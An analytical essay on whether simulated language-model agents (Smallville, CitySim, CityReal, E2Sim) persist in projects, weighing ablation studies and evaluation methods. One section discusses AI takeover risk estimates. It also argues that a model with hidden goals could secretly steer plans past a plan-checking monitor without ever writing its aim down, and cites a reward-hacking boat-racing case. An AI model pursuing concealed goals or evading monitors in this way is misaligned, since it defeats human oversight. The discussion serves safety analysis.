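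The narrower claim about the model is testable, and the design counts against its strongest form. The model gave the composition four hours although the prompt specified no duration, and its answers to the reaction check determine whether Eddy keeps to his afternoon plan. A model without a stored aim can still tend strongly to pursue whatever its prompt describes as important. So the absence of memory between calls doesn't prove that only the loop keeps Eddy at his music, though that may be true.

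Another answer is that the agent is the whole system, so the persistence belongs to the agent. People also rely on calendars and notes, and a person who needs a calendar to remember a dentist appointment is still the one who intends to go. If an intention is whatever plays the role that Bratman described, it can be partly in a file and partly in the model that reads the file.

Creel quotes a test from the computer scientist John McCarthy, under which ascribing an intention to a machine is legitimate when the ascription "expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person". "Eddy intends to compose from one to five" passes because we would expect a person with that intention to compose during those hours unless something came up, and we can expect the same of the Smallville character. "Eddy intends to finish his composition" fails because a person with that intention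 would stop on finishing and would look for more time if the work ran late, while the published loop has no mechanism for either. The whole-system answer is therefore reasonable for the scheduled activity and much weaker for the project.

Even if we call the persistence Eddy's own, an engineer still has to find out whether it will continue with a new model or an empty schedule.

A third answer is that only the model's dispositions count, because they remain when someone moves the model to another scaffold. This is sensible for predicting a model's behavior in a new setting, but it is too narrow as a general account of persistence, since it would exclude the persistence of a person who finishes a novel only because of a strict writing schedule. It also matters which disposition the model has. A model that follows any plan in its prompt is disposed to follow plans. It would be odd to credit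 it with a commitment to music, since with a different plan it would work just as steadily on gentrification research.

These answers differ partly over what "agent" means, which no experiment can settle. They also suggest different testable predictions about what happens when someone alters one part of the system.

### Goals in readable text

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini develop the whole-system answer most fully. They argue that the scaffold gives stored sentences the roles of beliefs, desires and plans by determining how the model processes them. They compare the language model to the agent's cerebral cortex. They are sympathetic to the idea that such agents really have beliefs and desires, but say their safety argument requires only that the agents behave as though they do.

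The safety argument concerns three known problems with training an AI system by reward. A designer may reward the wrong thing, as in a boat-racing game where the system circled in a lagoon hitting targets instead of finishing the race. The system may also learn a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training, or it may make decisions that nobody can interpret. With a language agent, the designer writes "try to win the race" in English, the model uses common sense to fill in what the instruction leaves out, and people can read the resulting plan.

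To estimate the benefit, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from Joseph Carlsmith's probabilities for the steps leading to a catastrophe, given that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AI that can pursue complex plans across a wide range of goals). They multiply the steps and then repeat the calculation with two sets of reductions:

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Modest reductions |
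|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than comparable unsafe ones | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| The power-seeking permanently disempowers humanity | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Product** | **about 0.10** | **about 0.0005** | **about 0.019** |

The large reductions lower the risk about 200-fold and the modest ones about fivefold, so their summary figure of roughly tenfold lies between the two. The reduction in the third row depends on people or other AI systems finding dangerous plans in the text and stopping the agent. If readable text didn't help with detection, that row would return to 0.4, and the product under the large reductions would rise from 0.0005 to about 0.005. The figures in the first two rows also depend on the assumption that the written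 goal is the one that controls behavior.

One objection is that a more advanced model might have goals of its own and write plans that secretly serve them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the model doesn't know its answers are driving an agent. They add that its training doesn't continue while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long-term scheme only by storing information in the agent's memory, where people could read it. They also suggest having a less advanced model check each plan and block dangerous ones.

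This reply is weaker for models that developers train and prompt to act as agents. Their prompts often describe the available tools and the results of earlier actions, which reveal a lot about the surrounding program. A lasting scheme also doesn't have to be stored anywhere. If a model has a stable tendency to favor some outcome, it can work out a similar plan from similar text at every call, just as a chess program can find the same winning idea after every move without storing it. The plan checker would process each action, but there might be no sentence stating the aim that connects them.

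A plan's text can also be readable without showing what the agent will do. A program could store every task as its opposite and reverse it on retrieval, which would mislead anyone who read only the file. Readers can avoid this mistake by reading the program too, as long as its rules for using the text are clear. In Smallville, an old plan in the memory stream and an entry in today's schedule may contain the same sentence, but only the schedule entry moves Eddy to his desk.

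Yum raised a different problem, that systems which reliably do what they are told are more useful to malicious people. Kirk-Giannini answers that the original claim was only about humans losing control of AI. If an owner can easily edit a system's goals, someone who steals the system can easily edit them too.

### The same afternoon from different causes

A toy calculation, with numbers invented for illustration, shows why watching Eddy can't settle the question. The model that chose afresh every quarter-hour, with a 90 percent chance of composing each time, had about a 19 percent chance of an unbroken afternoon. We can compare this *free chooser* with two other imaginary agents over the same 16 quarter-hours. The *plan follower* makes one choice, with a 90 percent chance of choosing to compose. A stored plan then keeps it composing, with a 2 percent chance at each later step that something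 displaces it. The *continuer* also has a 90 percent chance of starting to compose, but it has no plan. At each later step, the model reads what the agent has just been doing and has a 98 percent chance of continuing it.

Their chances of composing for the whole afternoon are:

plan follower: 0.9 × 0.98^15 ≈ 0.66

continuer: 0.9 × 0.98^15 ≈ 0.66

Behavior provides some evidence. Three unbroken afternoons in a row would be about 46 times as likely from the plan follower as from the free chooser. But even a thousand unbroken afternoons would not distinguish the plan follower, whose persistence is imposed, from the continuer, whose persistence comes from the model, because both have the same formula.

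In a busier town, even the free chooser would be hard to distinguish from the plan follower. If the chance of displacement rose from 2 to 10 percent per step, the plan follower's result would be 0.9 × 0.9^15, or 0.19 again.

The agents behave differently after an interruption. Suppose an experimenter sends each of them for a walk from 2:00 to 2:15. The plan follower, if its schedule is intact, returns to composing at 2:15 with probability 0.98, and the free chooser returns with probability 0.9. The continuer, which had seemed committed to composing only because nothing had interrupted it, now reads that it has been walking and goes on walking with probability 0.98. Its chance of stopping the walk at any of the 11 choices left before 5:00 is 1 − 0.98^11, or about 20 percent, and even then it may take up something other than music.

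*The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an online essay, makes a similar point with a robot that shoots blue objects and appears to have the goal of ridding the world of blue. When a gray projector produces a blue hologram, the robot keeps firing at the hologram and ignores the projector. This shows that the robot was following a simple rule that only looked like a goal.

### Interventions that could separate the causes

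The definitions of imposed, carried and model persistence lead to different predictions for four experiments:

| Intervention | Imposed persistence | Carried persistence | Model persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the stored plan | The project loses its default and may stop | It continues if other text still names the project or its next step | It continues from the record of past actions |
| Swap Eddy's plan with Klaus's | Eddy researches gentrification and Klaus composes | Each follows whichever project the text in the next call names | Each returns to his own recorded work when free to choose |
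| Change the model but keep the plan and other text | Little changes, unless the new model reacts to interruptions more often | Little changes if the new model follows the text equally well | The amount of persistence may change a great deal |
| Interrupt the work | It resumes if the old schedule is still in force | It resumes if the text for the next choice names the project | It resumes with only the record of past actions to go on |

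Deleting Eddy's plan means removing it from both the schedule and the memory stream. To test for model persistence, the experimenter must also remove the sentences in his description about wanting more time for the piece, while keeping plain records such as "Eddy wrote eight bars before lunch". When changing the model, the experimenter must reuse the old plan. Otherwise the new model would write a different one, and any change in Eddy's behavior could come from either the model or the plan.

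Deleting the plan also replaces the reaction check with an open question about what Eddy should do next. If he then stops composing, the cause may be the open question rather than the missing information. A useful comparison would keep the plan in the prompt but turn off its automatic execution, so that the model reads "one to five: composition" and chooses freely every quarter-hour. If Eddy composes as steadily as before, the plan's text is enough to keep him at work, but if he turns to other things, the automatic execution had been keeping him there.

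Removing one cause at a time can still mislead, because several causes may each be sufficient. If Eddy's schedule and his description would each keep him composing without the other, deleting only one would not stop him. An experimenter who only deleted them separately might conclude that neither matters. Deleting both in the same run would reveal the mistake.

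## What the Smallville study measured

Deleting an agent's plan is one way to find out what keeps it working on a project. Park and colleagues ran a similar experiment, called an *ablation*, in which researchers remove one component of a system and compare the result with the full system. They did this only in interviews, and only after the agents had spent two days under the full planning loop. They also let the town run for two days and counted how many agents came to Isabella's Valentine's Day party.

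### The interviews

The team wrote 25 questions, five in each of five categories. For self-knowledge, the agent had to introduce itself or describe a typical weekday. For memory, it had to say who was running for mayor, and for plans, what it would be doing at a certain hour. For reactions, it had to say how it would respond to a small emergency, such as a burning breakfast. For reflections, it had to say, for example, whom it would like to spend time with.

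Each question received five answers. Four came from versions of the agent with different access to its memory stream. The fifth came from a crowdworker who watched a replay of the agent's life, inspected its memory stream, and then wrote in the character's voice.

The team hired 100 evaluators through the online platform Prolific. Each watched a replay of one randomly chosen agent's life and could read everything in its memory stream. They then saw one question from each category and ranked the five answers to each question from most to least believable.

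Park and colleagues converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, which Microsoft Research developed for matching players on Xbox Live. It estimates each competitor's average skill from the order in which they finish, along with an uncertainty that tends to shrink as results accumulate.

| Version | Records it could use | Mean rating | Drop from the row above | Chance that the row above ranks higher |
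|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | Observations, plans, reflections | 29.89 | | |
| No reflections | Observations, plans | 26.88 | 3.01 | 69% |
| No reflections or plans | Observations | 25.64 | 1.24 | 58% |
| No memory of any kind | None | 21.21 | 4.43 | 77% |
| Crowdworker | The replay and the whole memory stream | 22.95 | | |

The percentages in the last column come from a formula in *TrueSkill*, the documentation for a Python version of the system:

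chance = Φ(difference in means / √(2β² + σ₁² + σ₂²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, β is how much a competitor's performance varies between contests, and each σ is the uncertainty of a rating, about 0.7 for every version. Park and colleagues don't give their value of β. With the default of 4.17, the calculation for plans is 1.24 / 5.97, or about 0.21, and Φ(0.21) is about 0.58. An agent with access to its plans would therefore beat the same agent without them in about 58 of 100 comparisons, where 50 would mean that plans made no difference.

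The effect of plans is small but unlikely to be chance. In a separate test on the raw rankings, every pair of versions differed significantly (p < 0.001) except the pair made up of the crowdworkers and the agent without memory. Park and colleagues report an effect size of 8.16 between the full agent and the one without memory, which they describe as eight standard deviations. The standard deviation is TrueSkill's uncertainty about the rating, so hiring more evaluators would tend to increase the effect size even if the gap stayed the same. The full agent would win about 93 percent of comparisons with the agent without memory, by the formula above.

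The crowdworkers had watched a replay of the agent's whole life, but the evaluators still ranked three of the four model versions above them. Park and colleagues included the crowdworkers as a check on basic competence, not as the best that people could do.

### What the smallest step shows about plans

Removing plans lowered the score by 1.24 points, less than half the drop from removing reflections and less than a third of the drop from removing observations. This does not show that plans matter least, because the team removed plans only after removing reflections and tested no version with reflections but without plans. The memory stream also holds plans, so a reflection drawn from it can repeat part of a plan. Removing plans first might therefore have lowered the score by less than 1.24 points, or by more if plans and reflections work better together.

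The observations also preserve much of the plans' content, because they include the agent's own actions. An agent that follows a plan to write at nine o'clock soon has a record of writing at nine o'clock. All five plan questions in the study's appendix are about clock times on the current day, from six in the morning to ten at night. Since the agents came from the end of a two-day simulation, a version without plans could probably answer several of these questions from its record of what it had done. Elsewhere the study gives an example question about ten o'clock the next morning. Even the full agent may have had no plan for that day yet, because the scaffold drafts one each morning.

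Park and colleagues report only overall ratings, so we can't tell whether removing the plans hurt answers about plans more than answers to other questions, such as what to do about a burning breakfast.

Some of the answers sound persistent. Klaus expects to be studying for his paper at ten at night because he needs to keep up with the research. When the interviewer describes a friend walking by, he says he is on his way to the library and doesn't have much time. This is the closest the interviews come to testing an interrupted project. But if the friend had walked by in Smallville, the scaffold would have run a reaction check and perhaps rewritten Klaus's plan. Nothing happened to his schedule after the interview.

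### Two days under the full loop

The most important limit for persistence is that all the versions had the same past. The version of Klaus without plans had still spent two days acting on them. He had gone to the library because of them, and the resulting observations were in his memory stream when the interview began. The experiment therefore tests how much access to stored plans improves an agent's answers. It doesn't test whether Klaus would have gone to the library without the loop, or whether he would have eaten lunch three times instead.

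Park and colleagues gave every version the same history so that they could ask each one the same question about the same life. If they had run the town again for each version, the simulations would have diverged, and the evaluators would have had to compare agents with different friends, conversations and memories. The team thinks this design probably understates the differences between versions, because the weaker ones wouldn't have followed the same path through the two days.

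It is plausible that the estimate is conservative for believability, since an agent that ate lunch twice would have an odd day to describe. But this isn't certain, because the evaluators compared each answer with the life the full agent had led, and an agent that had lived without plans would have had no plans to misreport. Even if the estimate is conservative, it measures how believable the answers are, and its 1.24 rating points can't be converted into hours spent composing.

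### Believable answers and later actions

An interview would still be useful evidence about behavior if agents reliably did what they said. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) compared how firmly agents committed to following a policy with what they later did under pressure. All three models expressed strong commitment in every run, but GLM broke it in 6.2 percent of runs, Gemma in 2.9 percent and DeepSeek in 5.5 percent. Because the stated commitment was strong in every run, it didn't help predict which runs would fail.

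*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found a closer match between words and actions in poker, where agents mostly carried out the decision they had just stated. Almost all the errors were mismatches between the agents' reasoning and that decision. However, a poker agent states its decision as part of making a move, while a Smallville interview is a separate model call whose answer the scaffold never executes. The poker result is therefore better evidence that an agent will follow an entry in its schedule than that it will do what it said in an interview.

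Judging answers one at a time can also miss contradictions. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) gives an example in which two agents talk and reach an agreement. The conversation looks natural, but their survey answers show opposed preferences and little openness to persuasion, so they should have disagreed.

Studies in this field commonly rely on believability. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) reviewed 35 papers on simulations with language models and found that 22 used subjective judgment as their only primary method of validation. As *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) argues, a simulation can produce a convincing phenomenon without a plausible mechanism. For example, the plan follower and the continuer in the earlier toy calculation could give an evaluator equally convincing accounts of an afternoon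 spent composing.

### Twelve guests and a party

The two-day run provides evidence about what agents did, but it had no comparison group. Park's team gave Isabella the intention to hold a party at Hobbs Cafe from five to seven on February 14. She invited people as she met them, gathered materials and spent the afternoon of the 13th decorating. She did persist over many steps, but her memories included the party, the place and the hours from the first morning, so at least part of this was carried persistence.

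By the end of the run, twelve other agents had heard about the party. Park and colleagues confirmed this by finding the relevant conversation in each agent's memory stream. Five of the twelve agents attended the party.

The team then interviewed the seven who had stayed away. Three cited conflicts. Rajiv, a painter, said he was focusing on his upcoming show and didn't have time to make plans for Valentine's Day. The other four said they were interested in the party, but they hadn't planned to go that day.

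The four interested agents are the more revealing cases. In the planning loop, an invitation goes into the memory stream, but the scaffold acts on the schedule. If the text for the morning's planning call doesn't mention the party, the model will probably schedule something else for five o'clock. The reaction check is unlikely to correct this, because it responds to what an agent perceives, and an agent at home can't see the decorations at Hobbs Cafe. So an agent could say it would like to go to the party and still miss it, without being inconsistent.

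People have a similar difficulty. Psychologists distinguish wanting to do something from an *implementation intention*, a plan that fixes when, where and how to act, usually in the form "if X happens, I will do Y". *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* cites an analysis of 94 studies with more than 8,000 participants, in which forming such plans had a medium-to-large average effect on reaching goals (d = 0.65). Psychologists think these plans help people notice the right moment and link it to the action. In Smallville, the scaffold starts the next entry when the time comes.

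Another possible explanation for the four cases is that the agents had no wish to attend until the interviewer brought up the party. Park and colleagues noticed that the model's training seemed to make agents too cooperative. For example, Isabella rarely refused a suggestion for her party, even a Shakespearean reading or a professional networking event. An agent this cooperative might express interest in almost any invitation.

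Faulty retrieval is another possibility. When an interviewer asked Tom about the party, he wasn't sure there was one, but he remembered that he needed to discuss the election with Isabella there. The scaffold had retrieved his plan for the party without the memory of hearing about it. Choi and colleagues later replaced the original interview method because its memory summaries often left out critical information. Their version gives the model up to 1,000 relevant memories in full.

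The same caution applies to Rajiv. He appears to have put his painting ahead of a party, as a persistent artist might. But his explanation came from a different model call than the one that wrote his schedule, and the scaffold may have left the party out of it for some other reason. In another interview, Rajiv said he hadn't been following the election closely, although he had heard about Sam's candidacy.

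Park and colleagues don't report how many of the five guests had the party in their day plans. Even if all five did, the plans might not have caused them to attend, since an agent with a stronger interest in the party would be more likely both to plan for it and to attend. A direct test would add "five o'clock: party at Hobbs Cafe" to the schedules of a random subset of interested agents and leave the other schedules unchanged.

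The sample is also very small. Five out of twelve is 42 percent, but if we treat the guests as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 68 percent. The guests weren't quite independent, because Maria invited Klaus, whom she had a crush on, and both came.

A simulation without day plans can produce a similar turnout. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) replaced each agent with two probabilities, one of telling an acquaintance about the party and one of attending, both estimated from a DeepSeek model's answers. With about six acquaintances per agent, an average of 11.4 of the 25 agents heard the news and 4.5 attended, close to the original 13 (including Isabella) and 5. The spread of the news depended heavily on the assumed network. About 7 agents heard it when each had four acquaintances, and about 19 when each had ten. The match therefore doesn't show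 that Smallville worked this way, but it does mean that the attendance figure alone can't be evidence for the planning loop.

Turnout was better in Choi and colleagues' three runs without the news article, although about as many agents, 12 or 13, knew about the party shortly before it began. Ayesha, Giorgio, Klaus, Maria and Sam attended the party in all three runs. The prompt for the next day's status required an exact date, time and location for anything scheduled, which could have helped agents turn a vague interest into an appointment. But these runs also used a newer model and had it reason step by step before most answers, so either change could explain the improvement.

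Two simulated days are also a short time for studying projects, because they include only one night and so only one chance to see whether an agent resumes its work the next morning. Longer or repeated runs would have been expensive, since these two days cost thousands of dollars. Park and colleagues call for longer observation and for comparisons between models. Even in two days, other agents' suggestions had begun to change Isabella's interests, and when someone asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it.

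## Simulations that change, remove or replace the planner

Park and colleagues tested one planner over two simulated days. Later researchers built simulations with different planners, and some removed part of a planner and reran the simulation, so the agents had to act without that part. In the 2023 interviews, agents lost access to their plans only after following them for two days. Most of the later studies measured how human the agents' behavior looked. A few also measured things closer to persistence, such as how long an agent stayed in one place or whether it still had a project two weeks later.

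### Flexible plans and reused plans

Two early successors changed the Smallville planner in opposite directions. *Humanoid Agents*, from 2023, made plans easier to interrupt. Its agents have needs and emotions, and hunger or anger can lead the model to rewrite the plan. In Smallville, an interruption had to begin with something the agent observed, but a humanoid agent alone in an empty house might stop working on its composition to eat a sandwich because it was hungry.

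*Affordable Generative Agents* (2024) made plans more permanent to save money. Its program stores plans and reuses them instead of calling the model again. If an agent gets ready for bed in much the same way every night, the program can replay the previous night's steps.

When Bougie and Watanabe (2025) introduced *CitySim*, a simulation of Tokyo residents, they ran both designs and the original for comparison. They had GPT-4o rate, on a five-point scale, how human the agents' daily activities looked. The original design scored 3.11, the version with reused plans 3.22 and *Humanoid Agents* 3.30. The reported standard deviations run from 0.18 to 0.31, so these scores are hardly distinguishable. *CityReal* repeated the comparison with newer models and got the same order, with scores of 3.16, 3.24 and 3.38. It also reports that 1,000 agents of the original design used about 70 million tokens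 (the word fragments that models process) per simulated day, compared with 22 million for the version with reused plans.

Replayed plans thus looked about as human as fresh ones at less than a third of the cost. An agent replaying Tuesday's plan on Wednesday makes no new choice to continue anything, and the judge can't tell the difference. The model wrote the original plan, so its tendencies still shape what the agent does, but the repetition comes from the program, which makes this an especially pure form of imposed persistence.

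The scores don't show that replay works equally well for projects. Brushing one's teeth is the same task every night, but an essay changes as the writer works on it, and an agent replaying a plan could work on the introduction every morning for a week. A judge who rates activities separately might miss the repetition, because each morning's work would look human on its own.

### Obligations first, free time last

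CitySim replaces the Smallville agenda with a schedule that treats obligations and free time differently. The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini to run 1,000 agents in five-minute time steps.

1. Each morning, it places activities that the agent can't easily move, such as sleep, work and medical appointments.
2. It fills the remaining gaps with meals, washing and essential errands. If an activity is shorter than its gap, the planner splits the gap and repeats the procedure on what is left.
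3. It leaves the other gaps empty until they arrive. The model then proposes three activities, imagines how the agent would feel after each, and picks the one that promises the most satisfaction.

Suppose a nurse in this city is writing a novel. Her shifts are in the schedule from the morning, so she will turn up for them by default. The novel has no reserved time, so at half past seven each evening she has to choose between writing, taking a walk and calling a friend. The same agent can therefore have persistence imposed by the schedule at work, while her persistence in a hobby depends on repeated choices.

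A separate store of long-term goals can help the agent keep working on the novel. The model revises these goals every month or after a major event such as a change of job. If "finish the novel" is one of them, the prompt can include it, and any persistence then comes from the stored goal. Four needs work against this: hunger, energy, safety and social contact. Each has a score between 0 and 1 that declines during the day. When hunger falls to 0.3, for example, it can interrupt whatever the agent is doing.

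Bougie and Watanabe removed these parts one at a time and had GPT-4o rate the results:

| Version | Activities | Dialogue | Mobility | Reactions to events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CitySim | 4.37 | 4.23 | 4.14 | 4.09 |
| No recursive planning | 3.72 | 3.85 | 3.80 | 3.65 |
| No long-term goals | 3.80 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.70 |
| No needs | 3.55 | 3.82 | 3.73 | 3.50 |

Removing recursive planning lowered the activity score by 0.65 points, and removing long-term goals lowered it by 0.57. Both drops are several times the gap between fresh and reused plans. Removing needs lowered the score most, by 0.82 points, which Bougie and Watanabe attribute to agents becoming unrealistically rigid because they could no longer interrupt or reorder their plans. Being able to change a plan therefore mattered at least as much for human-likeness as being able to make one.

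The table provides much less evidence about persistence. A judge may give a low score because an agent abandoned its novel or because it ate breakfast for two hours, and the average doesn't distinguish between these reasons. Bougie and Watanabe didn't count how often agents returned to a hobby or reached a goal. They also don't describe what replaced the recursive planner, so the comparison agents may have had a simpler schedule or none.

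The dialogue scores are another reason for caution. The planner doesn't write conversations, yet removing it lowered the dialogue score by 0.38 points. Perhaps agents with a muddled day have less sensible things to talk about, or the score may measure a general impression of quality, which falls whenever someone removes a useful part. Bougie and Watanabe describe the loss of long-term goals as most noticeable in dialogue and mobility, but in their figures it lowered the activity score about twice as much as either of those scores. They also acknowledge that GPT-4o may be biased toward the style of agents that run on a smaller model from the same family.

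### Intentions with a completion status

*CityReal* keeps this schedule and changes what happens in the gaps. When a gap begins, the agent forms an *intention*, a sentence about what it is trying to accomplish, such as running errands near the station. The program stores this sentence with an optional area, an expected duration and a completion status. A model call determines whether to continue, revise, complete or replace the intention when an activity starts or ends, the agent arrives somewhere, a need becomes urgent or the surroundings change.

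This call receives both the active intention and the current part of the schedule, so the model can compare a new option with what the agent was already doing. The printed reaction check in Smallville didn't allow this comparison. The completion status also lets an activity end when it is finished, not only when its time is up.

Here, whether the agent continues its errands depends on both the text and the model. The stored sentence carries the errands forward into the model's input, but nothing forces the model to output "continue".

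The *CityReal* experiments ran 3,000 agents in the Tokyo area on GPT-5.4-mini, with GPT-5 as the judge. Removing intentions lowered the activity score from 4.56 to 4.08 and the mobility score from 4.46 to 3.95. Removing recursive planning but keeping intentions lowered them to 4.02 and 4.06, respectively. The two removals had effects of similar size, and the study did not test removing both together.

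It also compares the agents' use of time with a Japanese national survey, a test that good prose is less likely to influence. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two, which is zero when distributions are identical, was 0.0016 for the full system, 0.0058 without intentions and 0.0071 without recursive planning. The planner therefore contributes to realistic totals of work, sleep and leisure. But removing a calibration step that adjusts the agents' prompts toward population statistics raised the divergence to 0.066, about nine times the figure without recursive planning.

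None of these measures counts how many intentions the agents finished, or how many they resumed after an interruption. The intentions are also small, such as finding an inexpensive meal before going home, which takes an hour. A longer project, such as writing a novel, would have to persist through the agent's goals, habits and memories, as in CitySim. *CityReal* offers a sensible way to represent a commitment within an afternoon, but little evidence about commitments that last for weeks.

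### Projects over two months

The simulation that comes closest to testing such commitments is *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, November 2026), which simulated ten people for 60 days, with six time slots a day. The characters work at a machine-learning lab, a small lending company, a children's hospital ward and a software studio, and gpt-5.6-luna generated their behavior.

Each character has *stage goals*, such as submitting a paper, which take many slots to reach. In every slot, the model may select an existing goal, propose a new one or select none. Goals it doesn't select stay on the list and keep their progress. A goal closes only when there is evidence for each of its completion conditions, and sometimes that evidence has to come from someone else. For example, when the lending company asks a bank to approve a new product, the launch goal stays open until the bank answers.

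E2Sim has no detailed timetable that keeps a character at one task unless something happens. Its characters therefore persist mostly because the program keeps supplying the list of open goals.

In early trials, Gong and colleagues found that characters acting directly on multi-day goals tended to finish long projects too soon, compressing months of research into days. The final design therefore has the model derive a smaller goal that fits the current time slot. Splitting plans made the days in Smallville more believable, and in this simulation it also keeps long projects from ending too early.

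Early success also came from the model's tendency to choose actions that turned out well, even when prompted to consider setbacks. The program now has the model write several possible courses of action, from good to bad, and picks one at random. Another model call then judges whether the chosen action happens fully, partly or not at all.

Gong and colleagues also generated 60 days from the same starting scenario with four simpler methods, such as giving the model the full history each day and prompting it for everyone's actions. With these methods, 60 to 74 percent of the actions the judge could assess were near-duplicates of earlier ones, compared with 22 percent in E2Sim. E2Sim also produced two to five times as many meaningful *event threads*, which are series of actions around one goal, problem or shared activity.

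This separates persistence from repetition. A researcher who "continues working on the paper" for sixty days looks devoted even if the paper never changes. In one excerpt from E2Sim, a researcher runs a new study, sees it fail, runs it again and then revises it after feedback. Gong and colleagues also ran Concordia, an older simulation framework, for seven days. Over a similar period, its output repeatedly described routine lab work and waiting for review.

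### Four continuations from day 60

Gong and colleagues then saved the simulation at day 60 and continued it for 14 days in four versions. All four began with the same characters, memories and unfinished projects.

| Version | Measured result | Ongoing projects |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | Characters had no active project in 1% of their slots on days 68–74; new threads averaged 8.7 actions | Work continued, with setbacks and outside distractions |
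| No new stage goals | No active project in 30% of slots on days 68–74; new threads averaged 2.0 actions | Existing projects kept characters busy at first, then ran out |
| No external events | Recorded responses to such events fell to zero, as they had to | In the printed examples, characters went on with project work |
| No random selection of outcomes | Actions that failed to happen as stated fell from 49% to 19%; exact repetition rose from 2% to 8% | In the printed examples, all three intended changes succeeded |

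The version without new goals gives the clearest result about projects. With ten characters and six slots a day, the last week contains 420 slots. About 126 of these (30%) had no project, compared with about four in the full system. Existing goals kept characters working for a while, but once those were gone, many had nothing lasting to do. Mei, who works on the hospital ward, went from arranging cover for colleagues' breaks to taking repeated breaks herself.

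The number of open projects had to fall because characters could finish projects but not add any. The drop in thread length, from 8.7 actions to 2.0, is more interesting, because characters could still pursue the same activity over several slots without a registered goal, and they still had their recent history and long-term aspirations. If gpt-5.6-luna had strong model persistence, some of these new activities might have grown into projects anyway.

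But the short threads also have a more ordinary explanation. Most characters still had old projects, and actions on those belong to threads that had already started. The new threads may have been mostly small side activities, which tend to be short anyway. The result therefore suggests that stored goals sustain long projects in this system, but it does not show how the same model would treat an unfinished project whose goal had disappeared.

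The consistency score, which measures whether changes in a character follow from what has happened to them, rose from 53.6 to 58.5 when new goals were unavailable. A character who takes a break in every slot is very consistent, so anyone who used the score to measure persistence would have wrongly concluded that removing goals helped.

In the examples from the full system, characters turned to a newly published preprint and a planned walk. In the version without external events, their counterparts heard about neither and carried on with project work. The counterparts look more dedicated, but they hadn't turned anything down. Eddy's quiet afternoon in Smallville is weak evidence of persistence for the same reason. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't directly capture how events redirect ongoing work, and they give examples rather than a count of hours. A researcher who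 stops to read a relevant preprint also may not have left the project at all.

Random selection affects how long a project lasts. With it, nearly half of all actions didn't turn out as stated, so characters had to try again or change course. Without it, more of their actions worked. A two-month project in E2Sim may therefore be long partly because random selection keeps creating obstacles. The length of a project can't measure how determined a character is, although continuing after a failure is still persistence, and a better test of it than an easy success.

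All these figures come from one run per version, so we can't tell how much they would vary by chance. The model that generated the behavior also judged the 60-day comparison. In a further check, model evaluators picked out the altered version in all six comparisons, but the researchers had told them which part was missing.

None of these simulations deletes an agent's existing plan during a run or gives one agent another's plan. E2Sim's saved state would suit such an experiment, since a researcher could erase a character's open goals on day 60 and keep the record of finished actions. Blocking new goals instead tests what happens after old projects end.

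### What a summary loses

Gong and colleagues also tested how well models recover facts from the 60-day history, using 80 multiple-choice questions with four options. Half were hard questions that required information from longer periods or several characters. Given the full history, gpt-6-luna answered 93 percent of the hard questions correctly and gpt-5.6-luna 90 percent. When each model instead read the history in order, kept compressed notes, and answered from those notes and the last three days of records, accuracy fell to 35 and 33 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

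This matters for any project that an agent tracks through summaries. A model that would otherwise continue a task could drop it because the notes left out what remained to be done. The test used questions about a simulated past, with no agent acting on the answers, so it doesn't show that projects fail at the same rate. It does suggest that an experimenter who finds an abandoned project should check the notes before concluding that the model tends to drop tasks.

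### Planned agents and real movement

All the scores so far are for simulated people. Two 2026 studies compared agents with plans to records of real people, which lets us ask whether agents stick to their activities more rigidly than people do.

Santos, Viana and Silva (2026), in *When Plausible Is Not Realistic*, examined movement around Greater Paris and Shanghai. CitySim isn't public, so they rebuilt it from its published description, including the schedule with empty gaps. They also tested AgentSociety, the open-source simulator on which CitySim is based. In AgentSociety, the model generates a sequence of steps from the agent's current state and needs, without a schedule for the whole day. They ran each simulation three times, using Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct for about 500 agents in each city, over seven days in Paris and ten in Shanghai.

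One measure was dwell time, or how long someone stays in a place. The researchers compared simulated and real stays using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average amount by which one set of durations would have to shift to match the other. In Shanghai, the distance was 36.4 hours for the rebuilt CitySim and 4.8 hours for AgentSociety, while two separate samples of real residents differed by 0.26 hours. In Paris, CitySim's distance was 30.2 hours, but the standard deviation between runs was 29.6 hours.

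The rebuilt CitySim agents spent too long at home. Santos and colleagues blame longer decision times and searches for very specific destinations. An agent with a birdwatching hobby, for instance, might look for a place labeled for bird spotting when a park would have done. An agent that stays home because such a search fails isn't showing commitment to a plan, so what looks like extreme rigidity may not come from the agents' schedules.

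Another measure was predictability, an estimate of how often the best possible guess about a person's next location would be right. In Paris it was 0.47 for real people, 0.54 for AgentSociety and 0.60 for the rebuilt CitySim. In Shanghai it was 0.67 for real people, 0.50 for AgentSociety and 0.69 for the rebuilt CitySim. CitySim's agents were more predictable than people in both cities, though only slightly in Shanghai, while AgentSociety's agents were more predictable than people in Paris and less predictable in Shanghai.

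These results seem to conflict with the original CitySim study, in which two months of simulated time use closely matched a national survey. The rebuilt version may differ from the original, and it used another model. But both results could be right. An agent that works from nine to five without getting up and one that takes twelve short breaks can work similar total hours. They differ only in the lengths and order of their activities, which are what persistence concerns.

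### An office under observation

For *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded 43 hours in a shared office with 11 cameras and sorted what people did into six categories, including using a computer, talking and having a meal. They then simulated eight-hour days for the five people who had been there most, using Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran each combination of model and method three times.

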